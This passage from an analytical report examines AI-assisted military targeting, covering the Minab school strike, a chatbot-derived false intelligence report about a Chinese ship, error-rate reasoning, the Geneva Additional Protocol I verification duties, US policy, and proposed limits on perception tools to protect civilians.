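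According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers who noticed an anomaly in the last day or two before a strike would normally have asked for such a computer comparison. Nobody has established that they did. A check that staff request only when they have doubts does not catch mistakes they are confident about, and confidence in this label was reportedly high. The comparison would have to run on every target to catch this kind of error.

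Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned Semafor about "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs", but he later said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Blaming "human analysts" in general therefore overlooks how many analysts the armed forces had trained and how much time they gave them.

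### The UN finding and the new checking tool

In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times notes that the mission's report is not binding. The report also covers a strike in Lamerd on the same day, which killed 22 people.

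The Pentagon declined to comment. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Neither the Pentagon nor the White House gave another explanation of how the school came to be on the list. The mission's finding concerns the duty to verify, so it holds whether software or staff made the error.

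Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. It looks for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person who knows about the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had caught or missed.

Such a tool can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose 5 of 1,000 target records are mistaken, and the tool flags 4 of those and 5% of the rest. It would raise about 54 flags, only 4 of them correct. An analyst who spends an hour on each flag would need 54 hours, instead of 1,000 to check every record. Wasting an hour on a false flag is less serious than making a false nomination, which can lead to an attack. But the tool would still miss one mistaken record, and its benefit would disappear if commanders approved flagged targets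 anyway, as CNN's sources say they did before Minab.

The tool's sources matter at least as much as its reasoning. If it reads only MIDB, it may not flag an entry that is consistent but outdated. It would have needed the analyst's note from the unconnected system, recent images or public information to find the school. One proposal from targeting experts is to compare targets automatically with sites such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon announced a similar AI project in June. Either tool could be tested on records known to be outdated, as Van Roo proposed.

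### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that a mistaken intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the same war. The intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

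An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's manifest, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The material combined secret intercepts with public information. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely and discovered where the claim had come from. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", and another said it "almost started a war".

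This was an error in interpreting text and intercepts, so it is not evidence of how well AI recognises objects in images. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was really carrying. Neither Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, nor the Pentagon answered CNN's questions.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. It put a chatbot's guess into the standard format of an intelligence report, which gave readers less reason to ask how anyone knew what was on board. Readers also had less reason to question the old label in MIDB, because it came from an authoritative database. In both cases, it would have helped to show who or what had produced the claim, when, and from what evidence.

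Somebody examined the origin of the claim about the ship before the operation began, which did not happen with the school. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that officials described no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so it is unclear whether a required check or one official's curiosity stopped the boarding.

### What inquiries can and cannot measure

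If Maven had been tested with accurate records in January 2026, it could have performed perfectly, and the test would have revealed nothing about what went wrong at Minab. The causes were a note left in the wrong system, an expectation the software did not meet, a deadline, and an optional review. Test designers tend to omit such factors because they do not consider them part of the tool. An inquiry that works backwards from the damage can find them, and an operator can then include them in the next test.

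Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

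An inquiry can also make a cause look more certain than it is. Investigators know the outcome, and a stale record looks like an obvious danger once it has led to a strike on a school. To measure how dangerous stale records are, they would also need to examine correct strikes. Suppose the records for 400 of 1,000 targets carried a warning about their age. If 4 of those 400 targets and 1 of the other 600 were mistaken, targets with a warning would carry six times the risk of a mistake. If the numbers were 2 and 3 instead, the risk would be the same for both groups. A single mistaken strike on a target with a warning could occur in either case.

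The Minab attack is not enough to establish an error rate. One known mistake among 1,000 targets would imply a rate of 0.1%, with a 95% range of about 0.003% to 0.56% under a standard formula for rare events. But the formula assumes that somebody checked all 1,000 targets. The world learned about Minab because so many children died and because the school had a name, a website and a clear outline in satellite images. A mistaken strike on a private warehouse, based on an equally outdated label, might have gone unnoticed. The 0.1% figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the true rate.

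US forces had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. If investigators chose 300 of them at random and found no mistaken identity, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1%, which still allows up to about 130 mistaken attacks. Even a reliable rate would measure how often US forces mistook civilian objects for military ones, not how many civilians died. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, cautions in The Intercept (2026) that the number of targets alone cannot predict the rate of civilian harm.

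The accidents also cannot show whether AI has made targeting safer or more dangerous. The Vincennes used no machine learning and killed more people than the Minab strike, but two disasters 38 years apart are too few to show a trend. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Car companies can support such a claim by counting crashes per mile. The military equivalent would be the number of mistaken attacks per 1,000 targets, with and without the software, for targets of similar difficulty.

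The Pentagon has made this harder to calculate. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database while cutting the staff who protect civilians. According to Truthout's account of his reporting, the database would have helped track incidents in which US operations harmed civilians, and the remaining staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence may not investigate Minab.

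## What law and military policy require of the operator

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions, is the main treaty on how armed forces may attack. Its rules apply whether the information behind an attack came from a scout or a perception tool, though the treaty does not mention software or error rates.

### The treaty rules

| Article | Rule | Example with a perception tool |
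|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | Applies while staff build a target list, before anyone plans an attack |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Staff check a nomination against recent information from another source |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods, to avoid or minimise incidental civilian harm | May include choosing between the tool and another way of finding targets |
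| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective | Nobody can do this once a drone has lost its link |
| 50(1) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | A man with a rifle may be a police officer |
| 52(3) | In case of doubt, presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use | The tool nominates a school |
| 51(4) | Make no indiscriminate attacks | Most of the tool's nominations are civilian and nobody filters them |
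| 36 | Determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances | Lawyers examine a tool before the force adopts it |

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers both the staff who prepare a target and the commander who approves it. If doubt remains after verification, the rules on doubt determine what to do.

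The treaty does not say how much doubt triggers those rules. It can hardly mean any doubt at all, because an identification from the air is never certain. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that the rule in Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. In the town from the earlier example, an average nomination had a 15% chance of being military, or 48% after a reviewer had approved it. A commander with no other information could not plausibly deny substantial doubt in either case, because the object is more likely to be civilian than military.

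Article 52(3) is also limited to objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as places of worship, homes and schools. A lorry of a type that both armies and builders use does not clearly belong in that group, but the duty to verify still applies to it.

Article 51(4) prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and methods that cannot be directed at one. If a force attacks every object nominated by a tool that is wrong 85% of the time, its method as a whole is directed mostly at civilian objects. This is so even if each missile is aimed precisely at, for example, a nominated bus, and the fault is a mistaken belief about the bus. The treaty does not specify an error rate at which a series of mistakes becomes an indiscriminate method.

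Because Article 36 covers use "in some or all circumstances", reviewers can find a tool lawful over open desert and unlawful over a town. Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system counts as a means or method of warfare, since it only informs a person's decision. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, notes that it is also unsettled whether a force must repeat the review when the model is updated, retrained or replaced. Companies retrained Maven's models overnight for Ukraine, so without repeat reviews, the review of a tool like this would soon be out of date.

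### States outside the treaty

The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but have not ratified it, and Israel has never signed. Customary international law still binds all three. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law.

Renato Wolf, in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, thinks the duty to verify targets is likely customary law in both wars between states and civil wars. He relies on a 2005 ICRC study, which also lists constant care, precautions in the choice of means and the ban on indiscriminate attacks as customary rules. The US accepts in its *Law of War Manual* that commanders must distinguish civilian from military objects and take feasible precautions to verify their targets.

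The rules on doubt have been more controversial. Until July 2023 the US manual said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The revised manual contains the presumption of protection described earlier, which brings US practice close to the treaty rule, whether or not that rule is also customary law.

It is also doubtful whether Article 36 is customary law. The United States has reviewed the legality of its weapons since 1974, but it does so under its own regulations, which it can change. US and Australian commanders therefore have much the same duty to verify a target, but the duty to review the tool has a firmer legal basis in Australia, which has ratified the Protocol.

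### Precautions at every stage

Most legal writing about these tools concentrates on the reviewer, especially the reviewer's time and automation bias. Wolf argues that the duty to verify also covers choices made long before a reviewer sees a nomination. A bad choice at any stage raises the risk of mistaken attacks on civilians, which verification is meant to reduce. In his example, staff carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, but the pilots attack from too high up to distinguish it from similar civilian factories nearby. If the law required care only in the assessment, careless identification could lawfully undo it. He also cites the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in 1999 because it mistook the embassy for a different building.

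The table applies Wolf's stages to a civilian lorry. He treats the threshold as part of choosing features, but it has its own row here because an operator can change it separately.

| Stage | What somebody decides | How a civilian lorry could become a target |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which classes of object are lawful targets | Staff include all supply vehicles, even those carrying food for civilians |
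| Method | Who or what sorts objects into targets and non-targets | The commander chooses a fast tool that makes more mistakes than the available analysts |
| Features | Which signs count as evidence | The tool relies on green paint and canvas covers |
| Threshold | How strong the evidence must be | Staff lower the required score to get more nominations |
| Classification | Whether this object belongs to the target class | The software malfunctions and the reviewer does not notice |
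| Identification and location | Whether the object at this place is the one on the list | The drone follows a similar lorry |

The features a tool uses to identify targets are either facts that make a target lawful or proxies, which tend to accompany those facts. If people are lawful targets because they are transporting munitions for an armed group, a tool that could detect the transporting would be detecting the legal reason itself. A uniform is a proxy, because an enemy soldier is a lawful target for belonging to the enemy's forces, and his uniform is only evidence that he does. Nearly everything a camera can detect about a vehicle is also a proxy.

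A proxy's reliability depends on its link to the legal reason, and that link can weaken when the operator moves the tool to a new place. A green canvas cover may be strong evidence that a lorry is military near a front line, but almost no evidence in a town where builders buy old army lorries. Wolf gives a more troubling example, in which most targets in the training data belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The tool may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a target. If a force then uses it where the civilians also belong to the first group, the tool will tend to mark them as targets.

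Combining weak proxies can help. In one of Wolf's illustrations, a person who shows all ten of a set of features has a 90% probability of being a target, and a person who shows nine has an 80% or 75% probability, depending on which feature is missing. Whichever combination is required, the result is still a probability, and somebody has to decide what probability is legally sufficient.

Wolf's article defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which non-targets are wrongly classified as targets, which is the false alarm rate. But its examples, such as two wrong classifications among ten proposed targets, usually describe the false discovery rate. In the town, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 would mean that the tool nominates 99 civilian objects alongside 90 military ones, so more than half of its nominations would be wrong. With a false discovery rate of 1 in 100, it would nominate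 about one civilian object. A lawyer who reads "1%" in a supplier's report must therefore ask whether it is a percentage of non-targets or of nominations.

As a first precaution, Wolf recommends establishing what share of the tool's nominations are wrong, because without this rate nobody can say what any further precaution would achieve. Suppose a better set of features would halve the share of wrong nominations but delay the tool's introduction. If 20 in every 100 nominations are wrong, the improvement removes ten wrong nominations per 100. If one in 100 is wrong, it removes one per 200. The law may require the delay in the first case but not in the second.

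Wolf's reading depends more on the purpose of Article 57 than on its wording. An engineer who chose the training data two years before a war is not obviously someone who plans or decides upon an attack. This problem matters less once a force uses the tool in an operation, because the commander who adopts the tool also chooses its features and threshold. The duty of constant care also extends to military operations in general. So even on a narrow reading, the operator has to take responsibility for the design choices it could have found out about.

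### How much checking is "feasible"

Lawyers usually define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. In Wolf's view, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit, mainly the civilians it saves, outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, danger to the force's own troops or missed targets.

He adds that the comparison uses a different standard from the rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. He also says that cost can excuse a force only from an additional precaution and can never justify an attack that breaks the basic rules of distinction or proportionality.

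Other readings give less weight to the burden a check imposes. On a literal reading of "practicable", a force must carry out any check it has the means and time for, unless the burden makes the check unworkable in the circumstances. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol is stricter still, stating that a commander who has even slight doubt must call for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance.

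The readings can require different decisions about the same building. Suppose a warehouse is 98% likely to be military, a drone could settle the question tomorrow, and the losses are those from the earlier example, 9 units for a wrong attack and half a unit for a day's delay. Attacking now carries an expected loss of 2% of 9, or 0.18 units, which is less than the half unit lost by waiting. Wolf's reading would therefore let the commander skip the check. The practicability reading would require the commander to wait, because the drone is available and the warehouse will still be there. The ICRC's commentary would also require waiting, because a 2% chance of error is a slight doubt. If the target were a launcher about to fire, all three readings would probably allow the attack, since there would be no time for another look.

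The treaty's text favours the practicability reading. The proportionality clause in Article 57 expressly compares civilian harm with military advantage, but the verification clause in the same paragraph contains no such comparison. Wolf's reading also lets the attacker judge both sides of the comparison, which is dangerous when the same commander is under pressure to produce targets. But some comparison is unavoidable. A force with one drone and 50 doubtful buildings has to decide which to look at first, and the likely benefit to civilians is a sensible way to choose. Wolf's test is better used to allocate scarce checks than to justify skipping available ones.

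Natali Gbele writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that feasibility depends on the available information, the time for verification and the technical means. She cites the lawyer Marko Milanovic's argument that because journalists identified the school as civilian from open sources alone, the military could presumably have done so too.

US staff had a harder task than the journalists, who already knew which building to examine. The staff had more than 1,000 targets for the first day, but most of the sites were not going to move, and the United States chose the date. If an open-source search took ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or just over eight hours each for 20 analysts. That is hard to call infeasible on any of the three readings.

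### Whether the law sets a maximum error rate

Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, or reasonably obtainable, at the time. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, describes this as a relatively subjective standard that leaves commanders a significant margin of appreciation. No treaty or customary rule sets a maximum error rate for a tool.

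The standard's main advantage is that it can account for differences between attacks, such as those on ships at sea and those on vehicles in a town. Schmitt objected to a fixed threshold on similar grounds. A commander may also know things that no score includes, such as that a market opens at eight.

The disadvantage is that "reasonable" gives little guidance to anyone setting up software that needs a numerical threshold. Vestner predicts that this need will gradually make the law more objective, because armed forces have to turn qualitative judgements into parameters before they can use such tools. It is unclear whether the resulting parameters would protect civilians better. A threshold could come to look lawful simply because many armies used it.

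*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026), a paper from a neighbouring field, proposes how confident a commander should be that an image or recording is authentic before acting on it. The paper accepts that the law sets no fixed figure, and proposes defaults of 95% for strikes in populated areas, 85% for strikes in uninhabited areas and 70% for reversible actions that involve no physical force. Under its procedure, the user defers the decision if confidence is below the required figure.

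Their numbers are about fake media, so they are not a standard for recognising targets. An authentic image can still show a civilian lorry. But applying the 95% figure to the town shows how demanding such a standard would be. The odds that an object is military start at 1 to 99 and would have to reach 19 to 1 once the tool nominates it, so the tool would have to be 1,881 times as likely to nominate a given military object as a given civilian one. With a detection rate of 90%, its false alarm rate could be no higher than about 1 in 2,090.

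Their method for combining sources also shows how a numerical rule can mislead. It treats the sources as independent, so two sources that each score 0.8, at full weight, combine to 0.96 before any adjustment for the base rate. If both sources drew on the same outdated register, the second would add no evidence, and the combined score should have stayed at 0.8. A commander could then reach the score the rule requires with evidence that, correctly combined, would fall well below it.

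If the required certainty were fixed at 95%, a force that made 1,000 attacks and was exactly 95% sure of each target should expect to hit about 50 civilian objects. Each decision would meet the standard, although the commander of the whole campaign could have predicted the total. The Protocol's rules on precautions mostly concern individual attacks, and lawyers have paid much less attention to harm that is predictable only across many attacks. A perception tool makes such harm easier to predict because testers can measure its error rate in advance. That seems a good reason to apply the duty of constant care to the campaign as well as to each strike.

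A third possibility is to compare the tool with the best available human method. Wolf provides a basis for this by treating the choice of method as a precaution. If analysts working without the tool would make fewer mistakes, using them is a precaution that the law requires when feasible. He stresses that tools are not inherently worse than people. Where the tool makes fewer mistakes, the same reasoning could oblige a force to use it.

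An operator can test this comparison by giving both methods the same objects in the same conditions, but it can conceal an increase in harm. If an officer approves 80 targets an hour instead of 30, as in the earlier example, the number of mistaken approvals per hour rises unless the error rate falls by nearly two-thirds. Being better than people is also a weak defence if the people were bad at the task. If they were wrong in half of all cases, a system that is wrong slightly less often is still unacceptable.

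The reasonable-commander standard is current law, and the other two approaches are best treated as evidence of what is reasonable. A commander would find it hard to defend an attack that relied on the tool alone if the commander knew that most nominations in a town were wrong, or that available analysts would have made far fewer mistakes.

### Assessing the tool as well as the target

Gbele argues that a commander whose staff use a decision-support system must assess the system's reliability as well as the nature of the target. Her reasons are that these systems can spread outdated data quickly through the targeting process, that people tend to defer to them, and that their workings can be so opaque that nobody understands a classification until after the attack. In her view, a human decision-maker who relies on information from a system that nobody has properly validated does not satisfy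 the duty to verify.

Her argument is weaker on the facts of Minab than on the principle. She writes only conditionally about Maven's part in the strike, and the known error was an outdated database label, not a detector's mistake. Her argument still applies if "the system" includes the database, because checking the age of its records could have revealed the danger.

On the opposing view, existing duties already cover all this. Gbele herself writes that the obligation stays the same whatever technology a force uses. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal for that country. It stated that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. A perception tool is a source of intelligence, and a commander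 can hardly evaluate intelligence without asking how reliable its source is.

According to Wolf, Israel is among those who also argue that one should consider the whole targeting process, in which staff verify a target as they would without AI. By this reasoning, the tool's error rate would not affect the lawfulness of an attack, because the later check would catch its mistakes. But as the bus depot example showed, that check may catch very few of them. Even a force that argues no new duty is necessary therefore has to measure how often the tool is wrong and how many of its errors the check catches.

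The disagreement is therefore mostly about who should do the testing. A battalion commander cannot run a trial with 3,000 civilian vehicles, but the armed force as a whole can, and it can give commanders the results in a usable form. For Blanchard and Bruun, the unresolved question is how far users may rely on such systems to fulfil their legal obligations. For verification, a sensible answer is that they may rely on a tool to the extent that somebody has tested it for that use in similar conditions.

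### What military policy asks of commanders

The principal US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it was last updated in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so this section describes the 2023 text.

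That text requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its other main requirements include software verification and realistic testing (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined. The text sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate.

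The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which by its definition need no human operator in the loop. It only subjects many of them to senior review. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than this. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The directive governs weapon systems, so it may not cover a platform that only recommends targets, even if a strike follows a minute later. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, and says this would require a new definition. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent attacks on US troops by autonomous weapons and by tools that recommend targets. He doubted that 90 days allowed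 enough analysis. A tool that mistakes a friendly vehicle for a hostile one may make the same error with a civilian vehicle, so safeguards against friendly fire could also protect civilians.

The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. By these definitions, a tool that works at the test range but fails in the town could be reliable but not robust. The memorandum also requires contracts or other measures to prevent suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help operators know when to test again.

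The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders "responsible and accountable" for the obligations it lists, which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The memorandum mentions civilians in war only in its statement of purpose, which says AI can help to minimise harm to them. A commander's responsibility for a mistaken strike comes instead from the law of armed conflict and other US rules.

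Congress has considered more specific requirements. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June 2026 that would require systems to let people supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each target selection. A central register would collect failures and near misses. Such records would supply many of the figures missing from the accounts of Gaza and Ukraine. The House version was much less detailed, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. The office that would oversee the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

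According to Liang, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy in January 2026 requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If a vendor can no longer forbid the use of its model for targeting in towns, only the law and the armed force's own rules restrict that use.

Britain's Ministry of Defence sets out its policy on dependable AI in Joint Service Publication 936. According to The Cove, the directive's standard is "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British framework refers to meaningful human control through involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. The Cove describes these standards as related and sharing the same legal basis. They imply different procedures and training, and a commander who works with allies may not know which standard a tool's designers had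 in mind.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding, but it is more useful on perception tools than most of these formulas. It says that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and that states should test it rigorously within those uses throughout its life. It also calls for training so that the people who use or approve a system understand its limitations and can guard against automation bias. A force that tested a tool on open ground and then used it over a town without further tests would be acting against the declaration.

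At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove.

### When the commander cannot inspect the tool

An article in The Cove describes an imagined Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide whether to act on a target recommended by an ally's model. The legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. The model's confidence is 0.94, based on 16 hours of surveillance by people the commander has never met. The commander did not build or review the model and cannot audit it. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not specify what standard applies to this decision.

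Australia is a party to the Protocol, so Article 57 applies to its commander even if the ally that supplied the model has not ratified the treaty. The commander does not have to understand the network's internal settings, just as a commander who relies on a radar need not know how to build one, but the evidence for the target must be strong enough. One of the questions The Cove proposes for legal advisers is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. If it is, the tool's opacity matters much less. If the score is the only evidence and nobody can say how often such scores are right in this kind of place, the commander does not know what the score means. When the target can wait, the duty to verify then favours finding out more, and the article notes that its readers can refuse.

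More than one party can be responsible for a mistaken attack. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when the soldiers involved made an honest mistake about a tool. If the attack broke the law, the state is still responsible when the error began in a supplier's software. State responsibility is the most dependable form of accountability because it does not require proof of what an individual knew.

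People who plan or approve an attack are responsible for their own decisions. An honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the duty to verify, but ignoring a warning or skipping an available check may. Criminal liability is much harder to establish, because a war crime of this kind generally requires that the person acted wilfully, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A commander who trusted a tool with an unknown error rate might therefore have breached the duty to verify without committing a crime.

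Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, which The Cove cites as its legal basis, require commanders to prevent and suppress violations by the people under their control. Commanders can be responsible for a violation if they knew of it, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it. A perception tool is not a subordinate and cannot commit a violation, so these articles do not make a commander automatically responsible for its errors, but they do apply to how people use it. A senior officer who learns that reviewers are approving names in 20 seconds, as the officers who described Lavender reported, has information that should enable them to conclude that violations are happening or about to happen.

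Not asking about error rates gives a commander little legal protection, because the rule covers information that should have led to a conclusion as well as actual knowledge. The tribunal committee also requires an effective system for evaluating intelligence, which makes it hard to use a failure to ask as an excuse. But if a junior commander asked for the test results, was told that none existed, and had no time to look for other evidence, most of the fault lies with the senior officers and officials who issued the tool without the information needed to use it lawfully.

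The Defense Department official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility on the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is legally correct, because software cannot stand trial or pay compensation. But the statement does not distinguish what the operator and the command each control. The person at the screen can reject a nomination, while only senior command can order a test in a similar town, set the threshold, decide how many nominations each reviewer handles, or withdraw the tool from places where nobody has tested it.

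## Choosing limits for a given tool and setting

After a commander has weighed the test results, the reviewers' performance and the state of the records, someone has to write down what staff may use the tool for. No official standard appears to prescribe how to do this. The procedure below is a synthesis of the evidence.

The operator first lists the ways the tool could lead to an attack on a civilian object where it will be used, and looks for test results on how often each one happens. For each failure, the operator then chooses a limit that addresses it, and names who may lift the limit and what evidence that person needs. If a relevant test was small, the operator uses the highest error rate consistent with its results. For example, if the tool raised no false alarms on 300 vehicles, the operator assumes a rate of 1%. If nobody has tested the tool in similar conditions, the rate is unknown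 and no attack should depend on the tool.

### Matching limits to failures

| Limit of use | Failure it addresses | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Named areas only | Mostly wrong nominations where civilian objects are in the majority | The command that approved the tool, after a test in similar places |
| Named classes only, such as battle tanks | Civilian vehicles that resemble military ones | The command that approved the tool, after separate results for each class |
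| Tested weather, light and camera angles only | Distribution shift | The unit, when conditions return to the tested range |
| A minimum distance from known civilian sites | Wrong coordinates and misleading surroundings | A more senior commander, for one named target |
| A maximum age for images and records | Outdated records | Nobody, for a fixed object: staff must get newer information |
| A higher threshold, or abstention | Misread images with low scores | The command that approved the tool, never the team that supplies targets |
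| Search only | A label that staff treat as proof | The command that approved the tool, after tests of the tool and its reviewers together |
| An independent second source | Mistakes that the tool and the reviewer share | The commander who approves the attack, if waiting would put lives in immediate danger |
| A cap on nominations per reviewer | Hurried checks | The command that approved the tool, after a drill with planted errors at the faster pace |
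| Monitoring with a stopping rule | Changes after approval | Testers from outside the unit, once they have found the cause |

A limit imposed because evidence is missing should be lifted only when someone supplies that evidence. The threshold for marking people as targets in Israel's Lavender system was reportedly lowered when targets ran short, so nobody with a target quota should control such a threshold. If a tool was restricted because of fog, however, a unit should be able to resume using it once the fog clears, without a general's approval.

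The right distance from civilian sites depends on how accurate the coordinates are and how far the weapon's effects reach. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir software that searches within a set radius of a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The software always searches the US global No Strike List, and the customer chooses the radius, any other data to search and the number of checks. A large radius can rule out a whole town. If a town of 20 square kilometres has 40 listed sites, circles with a 200-metre radius around them cover a quarter of the town if they don't overlap. With a 500-metre radius, the circles' total area is larger than the town. The list can also be out of date, and setting a radius around listed sites does not protect a school that is missing from the list.

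The maximum age of a record should depend on how quickly buildings change use. If 2% of a town's buildings change between civilian and military use each year, a record that was right seven years ago has about a 13% chance of being wrong now. To keep that chance below 1%, records must be no more than six months old. In heavy fighting, 2% might change every week, and the limit would then be only three or four days. A new photograph showing an unchanged roof does not update the record, because a building's use can change without any change to its roof.

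Under a search-only limit, analysts use the tool to decide where to look but do not count its label as evidence. This limit suits a tool with many false alarms. At ten minutes an object, analysts would need about 1,670 hours to examine all 10,000 objects in the hypothetical town, but only 98 hours to examine the 585 the tool flags, which include 90 of the 100 military objects. Hiding the label and score until the analyst has recorded a judgement is safer, because a label can sway the analyst.

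At the same ten minutes each, one reviewer can check 48 nominations in an eight-hour shift, so the town's 585 would take more than 12 shifts. A cap of 48 per shift works only if the remaining nominations are held for later review, and it makes matters worse if they go forward unchecked when the shift ends.

To monitor the tool, staff with access to other sources could investigate 20 randomly chosen nominations each week and suspend its use if four or more are wrong. If the true share of wrong nominations is 5%, this rule will stop the tool needlessly about once in 60 weeks. If the share rises to 30%, the rule has an 89% chance of stopping the tool in the first week. The sample has to come from all nominations, not only those that drew complaints.

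### The same tool in two places

Suppose the area with 100 military and 100 civilian objects is farmland near a front line, and testers tried the hypothetical tool there in clear daylight, measuring a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. With the losses from the earlier example, attacking without another look is best only if confidence that the object is military is above about 94%.

On the farmland, 90 of the tool's 95 nominations are right. If a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, 90 right and 1 wrong go forward, so about 99% of reviewed nominations are right. That leaves room for conditions to worsen somewhat. If civilians return, more than 94% of reviewed nominations will still be right until civilian objects outnumber military ones by about five to one. Haze is more dangerous, because if it raised the false alarm rate to 35%, as with one of the invented tools described earlier,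 only 93% of reviewed nominations would be right.

The operator therefore permits the tool to nominate military vehicles on this farmland, in clear daylight and at the tested threshold. A reviewer checks every nomination against current video, and staff make any other feasible checks. The law requires those checks even at 99% confidence. Nominations close to a village need a second source. The permission ends if the weekly sample has four wrong nominations, if civilian objects outnumber military ones by more than five to one, or if the supplier changes the model.

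In the town, 99 of the 189 nominations that the reviewer passes would be wrong, even if the tool's false alarm rate were no higher there. The operator therefore lets the tool search and count there, but not nominate. An analyst may still identify a target by looking where the tool points, but only if other evidence would justify the attack without the tool's label. Recent video of soldiers loading a lorry with mortar rounds might be enough.

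One missing test result could change the decision for the town. At the very high threshold in the earlier example, the tool would nominate 30 military objects there and about 5 civilian ones, and the reviewer would fail to remove 1 of those 5. About 97% of the reviewed nominations would then be right, but these figures are invented, and an operator would need to measure the real ones. Suppose the only test at this threshold covered 300 civilian vehicles on farmland and produced no false alarms. Even if that result applied to the town, it would not rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, the tool would wrongly nominate 99 civilian objects, about 20 would remain after review, and only 60% of the reviewed nominations would be right.

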